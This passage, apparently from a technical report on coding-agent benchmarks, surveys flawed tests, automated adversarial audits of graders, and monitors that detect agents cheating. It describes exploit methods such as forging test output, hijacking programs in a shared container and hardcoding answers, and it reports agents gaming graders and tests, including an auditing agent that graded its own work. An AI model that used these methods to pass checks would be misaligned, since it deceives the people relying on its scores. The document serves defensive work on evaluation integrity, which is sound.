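OpenAI checked for this opposite error in two widely used benchmarks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports the first audit, which covered 138 tasks that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500 in the whole benchmark, although the tasks OpenAI didn't audit may have flaws too.

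The post's summary attributes the entire 59.4% to tests that reject correct solutions, but its detailed breakdown supports a narrower claim. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that the task never mentioned. One test suite, for example, imported a function by a name that agents had no way of knowing. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that the task description left out. One task described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests covered three. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

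Over-strict tests can also reward memorisation. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task didn't explicitly ask for, so an agent could solve the problem as described and still fail. The model's reasoning showed that it knew the parameter from the software's release notes.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew that advice in July 2026 after auditing it as well. In the audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher then reviewed the flagged tasks, and groups of five engineers reviewed them separately.

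| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro, agent review | SWE-bench Pro, engineers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks in the benchmark | 500 | 731 | 731 |
| Tasks reviewed | 138 | 286 | 286 |
| Tasks judged flawed | About 82 | 200 | 249 |
| Tasks with tests that let incomplete work pass | Not counted | About 30 | About 69 |

The last row shows the number of SWE-bench Pro tasks whose main flaw was weak tests. Most of the other flawed tasks had over-strict tests, or descriptions that omitted or contradicted what the tests required. These flaws can make an honest agent fail, so wrongful rejection was the more common problem in OpenAI's reviews.

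Wrongful acceptance may still be common. The Verified audit looked only at tasks that a model often failed, and models usually pass tasks with very weak tests. Yu and colleagues tried SWE-ABS on 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks that at least one agent had passed, and in 97 of them the new tests rejected a patch that the old ones had accepted. Much of the gap between their figure and OpenAI's probably arises because they counted a task if even one patch failed, while OpenAI counted only tasks it considered broken.

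Current models still often write tests that are too strict. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang et al., 2026) had coding agents write tests for 619 software issues and ran them on 82,579 patches from other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 88.6% of the wrong patches but accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. They judged every patch correctly, including the reference patch, in just 9.2% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.8's tests were more balanced, rejecting 74.1% of wrong patches and accepting 76.5% of correct ones.

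A harness would do somewhat better than this, because it would discard any suite that rejected the reference fix. For about 41% of the issues, GPT-5.6 Sol's tests did not both fail on the original bug and pass on the reference fix. Lu and colleagues had also removed the easiest issues. But a suite that gets both of these right can still reject correct patches. In an issue about a web server's settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's tests gave the right result for the bug and the reference fix, yet accepted only 49.1% of the correct patches. They required an error message for an empty setting, which neither the issue nor the official tests called for.

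### Strengthening a test suite

A team can use these findings to improve a suite without making it too strict:

1. Measure coverage of the code that a correct solution changes, then run mutants on that code. Start with rule-based mutants, which are cheap, and add model-written ones.
2. For each real bug the suite misses, write a test that passes on the reference and fails on the mutant. If the task description doesn't require the behaviour, drop the test or amend the description.
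3. Run the new tests on several correct solutions that different people or models wrote independently. Have someone read every rejected solution and decide whether the solution or the test is wrong.
4. Repeat with new mutants until the suite detects nearly all of them.

The team should report the score on held-out mutants, meaning those that nobody used for writing tests. The team should also keep the finished tests hidden from the agent.

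One extra solution is rarely enough for the third step. If a test wrongly rejects a fifth of correct solutions, the chance that *m* independent correct solutions all pass, leaving the problem undetected, is 0.8ᵐ. This is 33% for five solutions and 11% for ten. PROBE's rewritten references help less than independent solutions, because renaming variables doesn't produce a different approach.

The solutions should also include some that failed the old tests. Lu and colleagues count a patch as correct if it passes the official tests. This is practical for 82,579 patches but leaves out any honest approach that those tests already reject, although they first removed tasks whose official tests looked weak or too strict. For a harness with fewer tasks, people can judge some of the failed solutions against the task description instead.

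The computing cost is modest. SWE-ABS used about $2.50 of model time and 18.5 minutes per task, or $1,250 and 154 hours for all 500 tasks run one after another. Running a large set of mutants can take longer. PROBE tries up to 330 per task, so at one minute per test run, 500 tasks could take 2,750 machine-hours. Many tasks would need far fewer mutants, because most of the mutation rules apply only to certain kinds of code.

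Human review is likely to cost more than the model. Yu and colleagues checked the new tests for all 500 tasks by hand. At 20 minutes per task and $100 an hour, that would cost about $16,700, more than ten times the model bill. Five engineers reviewed each of OpenAI's 286 flagged tasks. Those 1,430 reviews would take 715 hours at half an hour each. A team with less money could have one person review each new test and call in others only when a plausible solution fails. Most of this work happens once per version of a task, so it adds little to the cost of scoring each submission.

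## Attacking the harness before agents are scored by it

Adversarial review is a direct search for exploits that mutation testing can miss. Before anyone relies on a harness's scores, a person or another agent tries to earn full marks without doing the work, and the builders fix any flaws that let the attempt succeed.

Two projects from 2026 automated this kind of review. Wang and colleagues published the auditing program BenchJack in May, and Zhong and colleagues published their hacker–fixer loop in June.

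### How BenchJack audits a benchmark

BenchJack takes a coding agent, Claude Code in the published tests, through three stages:

1. **Reconnaissance.** The agent reads the benchmark's code to find the scoring functions, the correct answers and the environment where agents work. It marks each point where an agent's output reaches the grader and lists all the tasks.
2. **Flaw scan.** It searches for each of the eight flaw classes behind the Agent-Eval Checklist, and records where each flaw is, which tasks it affects and how severe it is. Automatic code scanners help it find dangerous function calls, but they are poor at finding errors in scoring logic.
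3. **Exploit construction.** It writes a script that runs the benchmark through its official entry point and tries to score without doing any task. It then revises the script to make it work on more tasks.

The last stage matters because a script that earns full marks for no work settles most disagreement about whether a flaw is serious. The exploit may use only the tools and information that a scored agent would have during a run. It may not change the benchmark beforehand or depend on a mistake by the person running the benchmark.

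BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks and scored 90% or more on nine of them. On the tenth, AgentBench, its exploit worked on 300 of 903 tasks. An earlier audit by the same Berkeley team scored only 73% on OSWorld, as Buntz reported in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (2026), but BenchJack exploited all 369 OSWorld tasks. Tasks that one attack fails to exploit may therefore still be vulnerable to a later one.

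These scores show what an attacker could do, not how often agents cheat in normal use. BenchJack reads the benchmark's whole code before it attacks, which a scored agent usually can't do. In WebArena it also went beyond its own rules, because the model standing in for the agent answered the grader's calls to the judge model. The exploit therefore graded its own work on those tasks.

### What happened after patching

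Wang and colleagues had Claude Code patch all ten benchmarks, and the patches stopped almost all the original exploits. They then ran BenchJack again on the patched versions.

| Benchmark | Tasks exploited before patching | Tasks exploited after one round of patches | Main weakness that remained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebArena | 100% | 6% | Loose matching of short answers |
| OSWorld | 100% | 8% | Credit for declaring a task impossible |
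| AgentBench | 33% | 15% | Some checks ran in the agent's container |
| SWE-bench Pro | 100% | 23% | Test results that a submission could forge |
| NetArena | 99% | 69% | Submitted code ran in the grader's process |
| SWE-bench Verified | 100% | 80% | Test results that a submission could forge |
| SkillsBench | 90% | 90% | Agent and grader shared a container |
| Terminal-Bench | 100% | 95% | Agent and grader shared a container |
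| MLE-bench | 99% | 99% | Hidden labels were in public data |
| FrontierSWE | 100% | 100% | Agent and grader shared an environment |

Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out on the command line, shows why so many patches failed. The patched harness put random markers around the test output and ignored everything outside them, so an agent could no longer pass by printing a false result. But the agent still had administrator rights in the container where the tests ran. It replaced a program that the tests depended on, so a false result appeared between the markers.

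The SkillsBench patch deleted suspicious files below a certain size, and the next exploit used larger ones. On MLE-bench, the patches moved the private answers out of the agent's container, but the public datasets still held the same records with the same identifiers. An agent could match those records to the test items and recover the labels.

SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Verified both run a project's tests on submitted code, so they make a useful comparison. The patched Pro harness cut off the network, made the workspace read-only, and interpreted the test logs outside the container. It also failed any submission whose logs showed a required test failing, even if they also showed it passing. BenchJack could still exploit 171 Pro tasks, all in Python projects. The Verified patches mostly blocked particular file names and formats, and an exploit that avoided those names and formats worked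 on 400 of 500 tasks.

Wang and colleagues conclude that patches held up best where the grader read output from a process, container or user account that the agent couldn't control. On the other benchmarks, the agent could replace the file containing each patch.

The team patched the four benchmarks at the top of the table in three rounds. All four ended with fewer than 10% of their tasks exploitable, and WebArena and OSWorld reached zero. The paper's abstract describes this as a fall from near 100%, although AgentBench started at 33%. The team picked these four because the first round had worked on them, so the result is weak evidence about benchmarks in general. A rate of zero means that BenchJack found no further exploits, but a different attacker might find some.

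### Whether honest solutions still passed

Wang and colleagues do not report testing honest solutions on the patched benchmarks. This is a serious omission because several of their patches would probably reject such solutions.

In OSWorld, the grader sometimes took the expected answer from the virtual machine that the agent controls. The patch scores every such task zero, which stops the exploit but makes those tasks impossible to pass. Another patch makes the grader accept an agent's claim that a task is impossible only after the agent has taken three other actions. An agent can still cheat by taking three pointless actions first, and an honest agent that sees the problem at once now fails.

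A patch to MLE-bench also made gold medals impossible to win in one competition. Submissions must now beat the gold cutoff instead of equalling it, and that competition's cutoff is 1.0, the highest possible score. The paper lists this among the patches that worked because it stopped BenchJack's perfect but stolen answers. On SWE-bench Verified, the patched harness rejects any submission that changes certain settings files, even though some genuine repairs need to change them.

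The number of exploitable tasks may therefore have fallen partly because some tasks became impossible for anyone to pass. To check for this, a team has to run a set of honest solutions before and after each round.

### Attacking without seeing the grader

Zhong and colleagues first measured how many tasks an agent can exploit with much less information. They gave Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 the task descriptions from five sets of command-line tasks and told them to find shortcuts. The models could not read the graders' code.

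The graders accepted 4,848 attempts. A judge model classified 75% of these as exploits and the rest as proper solutions. Of the 1,968 tasks, 323 (16%) had at least one exploit. The team checked the first 49 of these 323 tasks by hand and found no false alarms.

One task was to write a program that diagnoses disks from their raw health data. The test files' names revealed each disk's condition, so an agent wrote a program that read the names and ignored the data. Many tasks had several weaknesses that had to be fixed separately. In a task about setting up a virtual display, agents variously faked the software package, the running process and the program that reports the screen size.

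The audit found exploits in 13 of 89 Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks (15%), while BenchJack exploited every Terminal-Bench task it tried. BenchJack could read the grader and reuse one exploit on every task, so its figure is closer to the harness's total exposure. The 15% better estimates what these three models could find in a normal run if they tried, and it could easily rise with stronger models or more attempts.

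### The hacker–fixer loop

The loop uses three agents. The hacker tries to pass without doing the task, the fixer repairs the grader, and the solver does the task honestly. Before the loop begins, the solver gets up to four attempts at the original task, and the team excludes any task it can't pass. Each iteration then has three steps:

1. The hacker makes up to three attempts, with summaries of its earlier failures. If all three fail, the loop declares the task robust and stops.
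2. The fixer reads the successful exploit and edits the tests or the environment to block it. It can't change the task description. If it thinks the hacker solved the task properly, it can say so and leave the grader alone.
3. The solver attempts the patched task once. If it passes, the patch stays. Otherwise the loop discards the patch, and the fixer tries again with a record of what went wrong.

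The loop runs for up to ten iterations. The hacker can read the grader's code in the first eight but not in the last two, which test the patched grader against the kind of attacker the team expects, one that sees only the task and the workspace.

Fixers also share general repairs through a common repository, because many tasks use the same scoring code. On KernelBench, fixers working on 45 tasks contributed 171 changes. The final grader for task 001, a matrix multiplication, contained 15 of them, all from work on other tasks. To keep fixers from only copying repairs, the loop forces a new attack after each round of adopting them.

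### The KernelBench grader that rejected everything

Zhong and colleagues ran the loop on the 100 easiest KernelBench tasks but evaluated the result on task 001 only, because all the tasks use the same grader. They collected 15 exploits from public reports and had Gemini 3.1 Pro carry out each one about nine times. The same model also made 49 attacks without hints and 49 honest attempts. An attack counted as successful if its reported speed-up was at least 12×.

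The table includes both the grader that the loop produced and a version with its strictest patches relaxed afterwards.

| Grader | Known exploits accepted | Attacks without hints accepted | Honest attempts accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 62% | 76% | 98% |
| Iteration 5, as produced | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Iteration 5, relaxed | 41% | 61% | 98% |
| Iteration 11, as produced | 0% | 0% | 94% |
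| Final, as produced | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Final, relaxed | 0% | 0% | 98% |

The loop's own final grader blocked every attack, but it also blocked every honest attempt, mainly because of the patch that blocked a standard way of compiling kernels. To save time, the team had checked the grader with the reference solution instead of a solver, and that check missed the problem. A solver writing its own kernels would probably have exposed it, because the task instructions demonstrate the blocked method.

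One fixer noticed the problem at iteration 11, when it wrote an honest kernel of its own, saw it fail and narrowed the patch. This restored most of Gemini's honest attempts but only 22% of those by Claude Opus 4.7, because another patch broke a different style of kernel that Opus tended to write. In the next two iterations, the fixer imported the broad patch again from tasks where nobody had made this check, and the pass rate for honest attempts fell back to zero.

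For the later repair, the team showed a fixer the grader and an honest kernel that the grader had rejected, and asked in a single request for the smallest change that would let the kernel pass. The fixer relaxed two restrictions. The grader then accepted 98% of Gemini's honest attempts and 92% of Opus's, and successful attacks did not increase.

The same relaxation at iteration 5 let many of the attacks succeed again, because the low attack success rate at that stage came largely from patches that rejected almost everything. The loop did not have enough specific defences to do without those patches until iteration 8. The attack success rate alone would have shown little difference between the two stages, which is why the solver has to test every patch and should attempt the task in different ways.

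The repaired grader's 0% attack success rate doesn't cover attacks adapted to that version. The attackers submitted their kernels once, and the team rescored those kernels against each version of the grader. This is reasonable for attackers who never see the grader or its verdicts, but even for them, with no successes in 49 attacks, the true rate could still be as high as 6%. The loop's own hacker was also still finding new exploits when the run ended after 14 iterations, some of which were spent adopting shared patches.

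### A smaller gain on Terminal-Bench

The team used a language model as the solver on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks. Hardening the graders reduced the success rate of eight known exploits from 50% to 39%. The success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro's attacks without hints fell from 39% to 17%, but its legitimate pass rate also fell from 76% to 65%, a loss of about one in seven legitimate passes.

The solver didn't prevent this because it attempts each patched task only once. A single attempt can easily miss an over-strict patch, and up to ten patches can accumulate. In a task about repairing a logistic regression, a fixer added tests that compared the program's gradients with a reference. The tests caught attackers who had faked the signs of a finished calculation, but they also rejected honest solutions that had added regularisation, a common way to limit overfitting.

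A further experiment separated the effects of grader access and shared patches. Its starting rates differ slightly because they combine three runs.

| Loop | Known exploits accepted | Attacks without hints accepted | Honest attempts accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original graders) | 51.6% | 42.3% | 79.2% |
| Grader access only | 45.9% | 24.0% | 72.6% |
| Shared patches only | 56.2% | 22.3% | 77.0% |
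| Both | 39.5% | 16.9% | 64.8% |

The full loop stopped the most attacks but also rejected the most honest work. Graders with only the shared patches stopped almost as many attacks without hints, and their pass rate for honest work fell by only about two points. A team that expects its agents to cheat only occasionally might reasonably prefer this version, although it does nothing against the known exploits.

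### Can a weaker attacker protect against a stronger one?

Gemini 3 Flash was used as both the hacker and the fixer. The final attacks came from the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro and, on KernelBench, Claude Opus 4.7. Zhong and colleagues conclude that a weaker model can harden a harness against stronger ones if it can read the grader and share patches.

Hackers that can read the grader don't have to guess at its weaknesses. On KernelBench, hackers with this access twice found the exploit that slows down the reference, while none of 49 attempts without access did. The resulting patch isolates the reference from the submission, so it also stops a stronger model that arrives at the same idea in a different way.

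When the hacker could not read the grader and the fixers did not share patches, the loop stopped too early, marking task 001 as robust at iteration 2. Opus 4.7's attacks without hints still succeeded 61% of the time, the same rate as before any patching. When the hacker could read the grader but the fixers still did not share patches, the success rate of these attacks fell to zero.

This is good evidence for a narrower claim than the general one, because the stronger attackers could not read the grader, run it or see their scores, so the weaker model always had more information. Many research agents face fewer restrictions, and some can run the scorer hundreds of times. Zhong and colleagues didn't test a strong attacker with the same access as the weak one. BenchJack had that access on its own patched version of Terminal-Bench, and it exploited 95% of the tasks.

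The known exploits on Terminal-Bench show another limit. People devised all eight, and each one tampers with programs, libraries or processes that the tests rely on. The most successful exploit, which leaves a process running after the agent's turn, passed 73% of the time after hardening, down from 87%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that such exploits take creative leaps that agents currently don't make, which would explain why the hacker's attacks did not lead to patches for them.

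Poor isolation is probably just as important, because the tests run in the same container as the agent. With shared patches alone, the known exploits succeeded slightly more often than on the original graders, possibly because the patches added more scripts to hijack.

Changing the grader can't fix some tasks. One such task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the contents. From inside the container, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion. The team would have to give the harness access to the underlying storage or drop the task.

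### Reviews in regular use

Terminal-Bench 2.0 already includes a simpler review. According to Zhong and colleagues, an agent tries once to exploit each task, and people read the record of its attempt. They can recognise an honest solution or a near miss that a pass-or-fail result would hide.

Attacking each task only once can miss exploitable tasks, though. In the tests on 77 original Terminal-Bench tasks, a single attack without hints succeeded 39% of the time, while at least one of three attacks succeeded on 56% of tasks. One attempt per task would thus have found only about 70% of the tasks that three attempts exposed. A single round of attacks also can't test the patches made in response to it.

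*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), from the Chinese technology company Xiaomi, describes how the company prepared coding tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and learns from the scores. Engineers first removed traces of the solutions, such as build logs, later repository history and cached files, and cut off network access. A "hack agent" then repeatedly searched for remaining exploits, starting from examples seen in early experiments.

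The hack agent found many exploits that the clean-up had missed and that nobody had seen during training. Xiaomi kept tightening the environments and rerunning the agent until it could no longer exploit any of them. As with BenchJack, the stopping point depends on how good the attacker is.

Xiaomi also looks for tests that reject honest work. A coding agent attempts each task four times. An auditing agent then reads the task, the tests and all four attempts, decides for itself which attempts are correct, and compares its verdicts with the scores. A wrong attempt that passed suggests that the tests are too weak, while a correct one that failed suggests that they are too strict or that something broke during the run. Four attempts are more likely to expose an over-strict test than the hacker–fixer loop's single attempt, provided the auditing agent judges them correctly. Repeating this audit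 after every clean-up would make sense, since removing files and network access can also break honest work.

Training also tests the harness far more heavily than any review beforehand. Each step of Xiaomi's training uses about 25,000 attempts, so an exploit that occurs once in 10,000 attempts would appear two or three times per step, and the reward would reinforce it. Xiaomi therefore audits the model's attempts throughout training and sets the reward for confirmed exploits to zero.

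## Reviewing high scores before accepting them

A harness that blocks every planned attack may still accept an exploit nobody thought of. Inspecting the submission behind a result is therefore the last check before the result counts. Teams can rarely read every submission closely, so they have to decide which scores to review, who or what reviews them, and what happens to a result that fails.

### Which scores to review

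A sudden jump in score is the most obvious reason to review an entry. *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran* is a contestant's account of a GPU contest to decompose batches of symmetric matrices. An entry with a time of 1.203 milliseconds briefly took first place, while the fastest legitimate version the contestant had validated took 29.932 milliseconds, about 25 times as long. The leading entry relied on cached results, so the computation did not run during the timed period. The entry later came off the leaderboard.

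*CUDA-L1* (2025), which trains a model to write GPU kernels, automates this trigger. When the reward jumps, a second model checks whether the code exploits the scoring. It receives the three most similar cases from a database of past exploits, and the system adds each newly detected exploit to that database.

A gain that doesn't appear on related tasks is another reason to read the transcripts. Poolside discovered that its model was reading fixes from the repository history after the model's score rose on one benchmark but not on others. A genuine but specialised improvement can produce the same pattern, so the pattern alone isn't grounds for rejecting the result.

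Scores beyond what is possible need less judgement. Kernels have the hardware limit, and some other tasks have limits of their own. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) had agents write programs that pack 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1. The score is the sum of the circles' radii. Since the circles can't overlap, their total area is at most 1, and it follows that

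Σ*r*ᵢ ≤ √(26/π) ≈ 2.88.

The best known packings score about 2.636. In some runs without a review, the top program scored more than 10¹⁰. A single comparison with the best known score would reject such a program before anyone read its code.

Reviewers should also look at anything the automatic checks can't read. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for kernels on Ascend AI processors, requires manual review of submissions that load precompiled binaries.

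None of these triggers would catch a small false gain, such as the 3 to 5% that caching programs once got by under-reporting their memory use. A harness should therefore also review a random sample of ordinary scores, as well as the final winner, even if its lead is narrow.

### KernelGuard

KernelBot runs open competitions in which people and their coding agents submit GPU kernels. Its evaluation code is public, so contestants can study the grader. Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, in *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, describe the review system they added after finding exploits that ranged from altered timers to physically impossible scores. It has three parts:

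1. Fixed rules, which experts wrote at first, search the code for known exploits.
2. Hardware-limit checks reject impossible speeds. The limits are conservative, which lowers the risk of rejecting a very fast but honest kernel.
3. A judge model with access to tools looks for exploits that the rules miss. When it is highly confident in a finding, the finding becomes a new rule.

With the third part, the judge needs to work out each type of exploit only once. After that, a rule can detect it with little compute and give the same result every time, and people can read the rule to see why a kernel failed. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) lists a similar system, CAKE, whose verification rules also came from earlier failures.

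Promotion can also make a mistake permanent. If the judge misreads a legitimate technique as an exploit, the resulting rule will reject every later kernel that uses it. The released detector, documented on PyPI's *KernelGuard* page, has an audit mode that compares its rules with manual reviews. It also has a strict profile that flags more submissions than the default. This profile is better for selecting submissions for human review than for rejecting them automatically, since it will probably flag more legitimate submissions too.

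Baslak and colleagues measured KernelGuard on three live AMD competitions that received 182,798 submissions over 32 days. Before KernelGuard was introduced, 4,889 of 141,800 submissions (3.45%) were hacked. Afterwards, 152 of 40,998 (0.37%) were. At the earlier rate, the second group would have contained about 1,410 hacked submissions.

This is the best evidence so far from a system in real use, but it is a before-and-after comparison with no control group. The contestants, or the mix of the three competitions, may have changed between the two periods. The count also includes only detected exploits, so the totals can't show whether contestants stopped submitting exploits or a larger share went unnoticed. Neither rate shows how many honest kernels KernelGuard rejected.

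### How far to trust a judge model

*EvilGenie*, first published in November 2025, compared three ways to detect exploits. Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI each attempted 154 hard programming problems in a folder where they could read and edit the tests. For each submission, *EvilGenie* ran held-out tests, checked whether the agent had edited or deleted the test files, and asked judge models to read the problem and the final code. A person then reviewed the flagged cases.

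File-edit detection was the least useful check. On the problems with sound tests, only Gemini changed or deleted test files, and its solutions there were correct. It seems to have deleted the files as routine cleanup. The check caught none of the answers that Codex and Claude Code had hardcoded.

Held-out tests did better. Across all problems, they rejected 14 submissions that had passed the visible tests. Seven of these were exploits, three were partial solutions that happened to fit the visible cases, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three more partial solutions, all from Claude Code, also passed the held-out tests.

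The judges were the most accurate. On 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code, the GPT-5 judge wrongly flagged about 1% of the honest ones and missed two of the 12 exploits. Both misses involved a problem with an incorrect test case. The judge didn't see the test cases, so code that matched the wrong answer could look like an honest mistake. Two false alarms came from code that solved the problem and then adjusted the number of decimal places to match the tests.

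With only 12 exploits, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 48%. The measured rate could also be too low because the reviewer checked only a sample of the submissions that no method had flagged.

The case for using judges is weaker on harder tasks. *EvilGenie* reports that METR measured the same miss rate on its more complex tasks, but a false-alarm rate of 4.6%. It also cites a study in which judges did much worse on SWE-bench's large codebases than on short programming problems.

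A false-alarm rate of a few per cent matters a lot when exploits are rare. The table applies the two sets of error rates to 10,000 submissions, using the shares of hacked submissions from before and after KernelGuard. The results are hypothetical because neither set of error rates describes KernelGuard's own judge.

| Hacked submissions | False-alarm rate | Exploits caught | Honest submissions flagged | Flags that are correct |
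| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.45% | 1.0% | 287 | 97 | 75% |
| 3.45% | 4.6% | 287 | 444 | 39% |
| 0.37% | 1.0% | 31 | 100 | 24% |
| 0.37% | 4.6% | 31 | 458 | 6% |

As the other defences improve, a larger share of the judge's flags will be wrong, even if the judge is as accurate as before. This is a strong reason to confirm a flag before rejecting a result. It is also a reason to review mainly the highest scores, where exploits are more common and there are fewer honest submissions to flag by mistake.

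Later work on kernels supports using judges in addition to held-out tests. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 independently read each kernel, its reference and its measured gains in speed and memory. This audit found six confirmed exploits that had survived both a hidden test suite and a fairer speed baseline. The judges could also answer that they were uncertain, which gives people a list of cases to read.

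Quick checks can run first so that the judge has fewer submissions to review. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) calls its judge only after a kernel has passed a static check of the code. The judge's prompt lists known types of exploit and adds an "unknown category" label so that the judge can flag others. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) instead has a judge read all submissions before they are run, mainly to catch patterns too complex for its automatic checks.

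### A second agent inside the search

Reviewing programs only at the end of an evolutionary search is too late, because by then an exploit may have become the parent of hundreds of programs. Vesper, a search system by Ishibashi and colleagues, therefore reviews every program as soon as it has a score. A separate agent reads the code and decides whether the program solves the problem or exploits the scorer. Vesper keeps flagged programs out of the pool of potential parents.

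The reviewing agent always ran on GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, an inexpensive model. When the stronger GPT-5.2-Codex wrote the programs, the reviewer flagged 7.8% of them in one setting and 16.6% in another, where the agents could consult a database of past attempts. It flagged none when GPT-5.1-Codex-mini wrote the programs. This result is plausible because the weaker model's top scores stayed within the possible range even without a reviewer.

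Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models produce more exploits, but they tested only two models on one task, with two runs per setting. They also report no human check of the flags, so some of the flags behind the 7.8% and 16.6% figures may be false alarms.

The benefit to the search is less clear than the paper suggests in reporting that review improved the stronger model's results. In runs without the database, the best valid score was 2.63599 with or without review, once the team had discarded scores above 3. With the database, the reviewed runs did slightly worse. On this task, a simple cap on the score worked about as well as a second agent. A reviewer should be more useful when exploits produce believable scores, as most of the damaging ones do.

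The review also used up part of the token budget. When the database was off, the stronger model produced a quarter fewer programs with the review (338) than without it (452).

### Learning from failed exploits

Judges and rules usually check for successful exploits, but some attempts fail. In *EvilGenie*, two of the three solutions that Claude Code hardcoded for problems with sound tests failed even the visible tests. Labeling such attempts as honest would train a monitor to overlook hardcoding.

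*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 173,561 attempts at programming problems by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and gave each attempt two labels. The first records whether the final files contain a shortcut, such as a weakened test or a hardcoded output. The second records whether the shortcut also worked, meaning the submission passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones. In the part of the evaluation set where the agent could edit the tests, 2,478 attempts contained a shortcut, but it worked in only 333 of them.

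The team then trained the same types of monitor on each label. Each monitor's score is the chance that it rates a shortcut as more suspicious than an honest attempt at the same problem, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With editable tests, monitors trained to flag all shortcuts scored 0.96 to 0.998, while those trained to flag only successful ones scored 0.13 to 0.65 at recognising attempts. Most of the latter did worse than guessing because they had learned from labels that marked failed shortcuts as acceptable.

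HackTrace's best practical monitor combines simple features of the final files with the model's internal states as it writes. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught 99% of shortcuts and added about 8 milliseconds per attempt. Qwen3-8B itself scored 0.785 when prompted to act as a judge, while a basic classifier using 22 features of the code and tests scored 0.985. A judge's accuracy therefore depends heavily on the model used, and *EvilGenie*'s results for GPT-5 don't carry over to a small model.

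In most of these attempts, the prompt told the agent to pass the tests by any means necessary. Jiang and colleagues also tried more neutral wording, without retraining the monitors. When the tests were read-only, only 37 of 4,000 attempts contained a shortcut, and the monitors they tried caught 70 to 87% of those. When the agent could edit the tests, 19.5% of attempts still contained a shortcut, and the monitors caught 76 to 96% of those.

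The 99% figure is thus probably too optimistic for ordinary use. The method also needs access to the model's internal states, which a harness doesn't have when it scores a proprietary agent through an API.

### Reading the agent's transcript

A submission may give no sign of how the agent obtained it. A bug fix that an agent copied from the web can be identical to one it worked out, and only the transcript, the record of the agent's messages and actions, shows the difference. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) built a tool that searches old transcripts for cheating, and published advice based on the experience in late 2025. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends the following:

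- Start with reviewer models that flag too much, for example every web search or every successful solution that differs from the intended one. People can then check the flags and narrow the criteria.
- Use several models independently. Their disagreements show which rules are unclear, and combining their verdicts reduces the effect of one model's mistakes.
- Tell the reviewers whether the attempt succeeded and what the intended solution was. This made them considerably more reliable on security puzzles, where they had been flagging legitimate solutions.
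- Give examples for each benchmark of what counts as cheating and what doesn't.
- Have reviewers return the numbers of the relevant messages so that people can check them quickly, and store the human verdicts for testing later versions.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends making reviewers cite passages, because this reduces false claims. It also warns against stopping at the first sign of a behaviour if the agent might change course later, such as when a model refuses a task at first and then does it. Similarly, an agent might try a shortcut but submit honest work.

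In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman report how often CAISI's tool found agents succeeding by cheating. It found such successes in 0.3% of transcripts on Cybench, a set of security puzzles. On SWE-bench Verified, agents succeeded by looking up newer code in 0.1% of transcripts and by gaming the tests in 0.2%. The rate was 4.8% on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, mostly because agents could crash a server without using the security hole they were supposed to exploit. People confirmed each of these cases, but the tool may have missed others, so these are minimum rates.

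CAISI found that failed attempts were much more common than successful ones. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess the secret string on at least one Cybench puzzle, and none of the guesses worked. A reviewer can still use failed attempts to decide which of an agent's other results to read first.

### What happens to a rejected result

A rejected result should no longer affect the ranking or later work. In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026), a kernel that fails code inspection can never become the task's best attempt, however fast it is. Vesper applies the same principle to a search by barring flagged results from being used as parents.

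In a benchmark with many tasks, the team also has to choose whether to fail a cheated attempt or discard it. CAISI suggests discarding cheated attempts if they are rare and failing them automatically if they are common. Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 10 and fails the rest. Its score is 50% if the cheated tasks count as failures and 50/90, or 56%, if they are discarded. Counting them as failures is fairer when comparing agents, because discarding them would raise the score of an agent that cheats on hard tasks.

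If the score also trains the agent, the penalty has to be large enough to make a detected exploit worth less than an honest failure. Jiang and colleagues tested rewards of the form

*R* − λψ,

where *R* is 1 if the visible tests pass and 0 otherwise, and ψ is the monitor's suspicion on a scale from 0 to 1. With λ at 0.5, even an exploit that the monitor is certain about earns 0.5, while an honest failure earns about 0. In the first 120 training steps, 81% of passing solutions still cheated at that setting. With λ at 2 or 10, the share was 1 to 5%.

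Such penalties also punish honest work that a monitor flags by mistake, so a doubtful result needs an intermediate status. CANN Bench restricts kernels that use several of the Ascend processor's task queues, instead of ranking them fully, until it can observe those queues reliably. A harness could similarly hold a flagged score as provisional while a person reads the code. A clean re-run can help show whether a surprising gain was luck, but it can't rule out an exploit that works every time.

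Each confirmed exploit is also a reason to recheck results the harness has already accepted. KernelGuard's released detector can scan archives of submissions, so a team that adds a rule can apply it to every earlier submission and correct the leaderboard.

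## Budgeting the cost in research throughput

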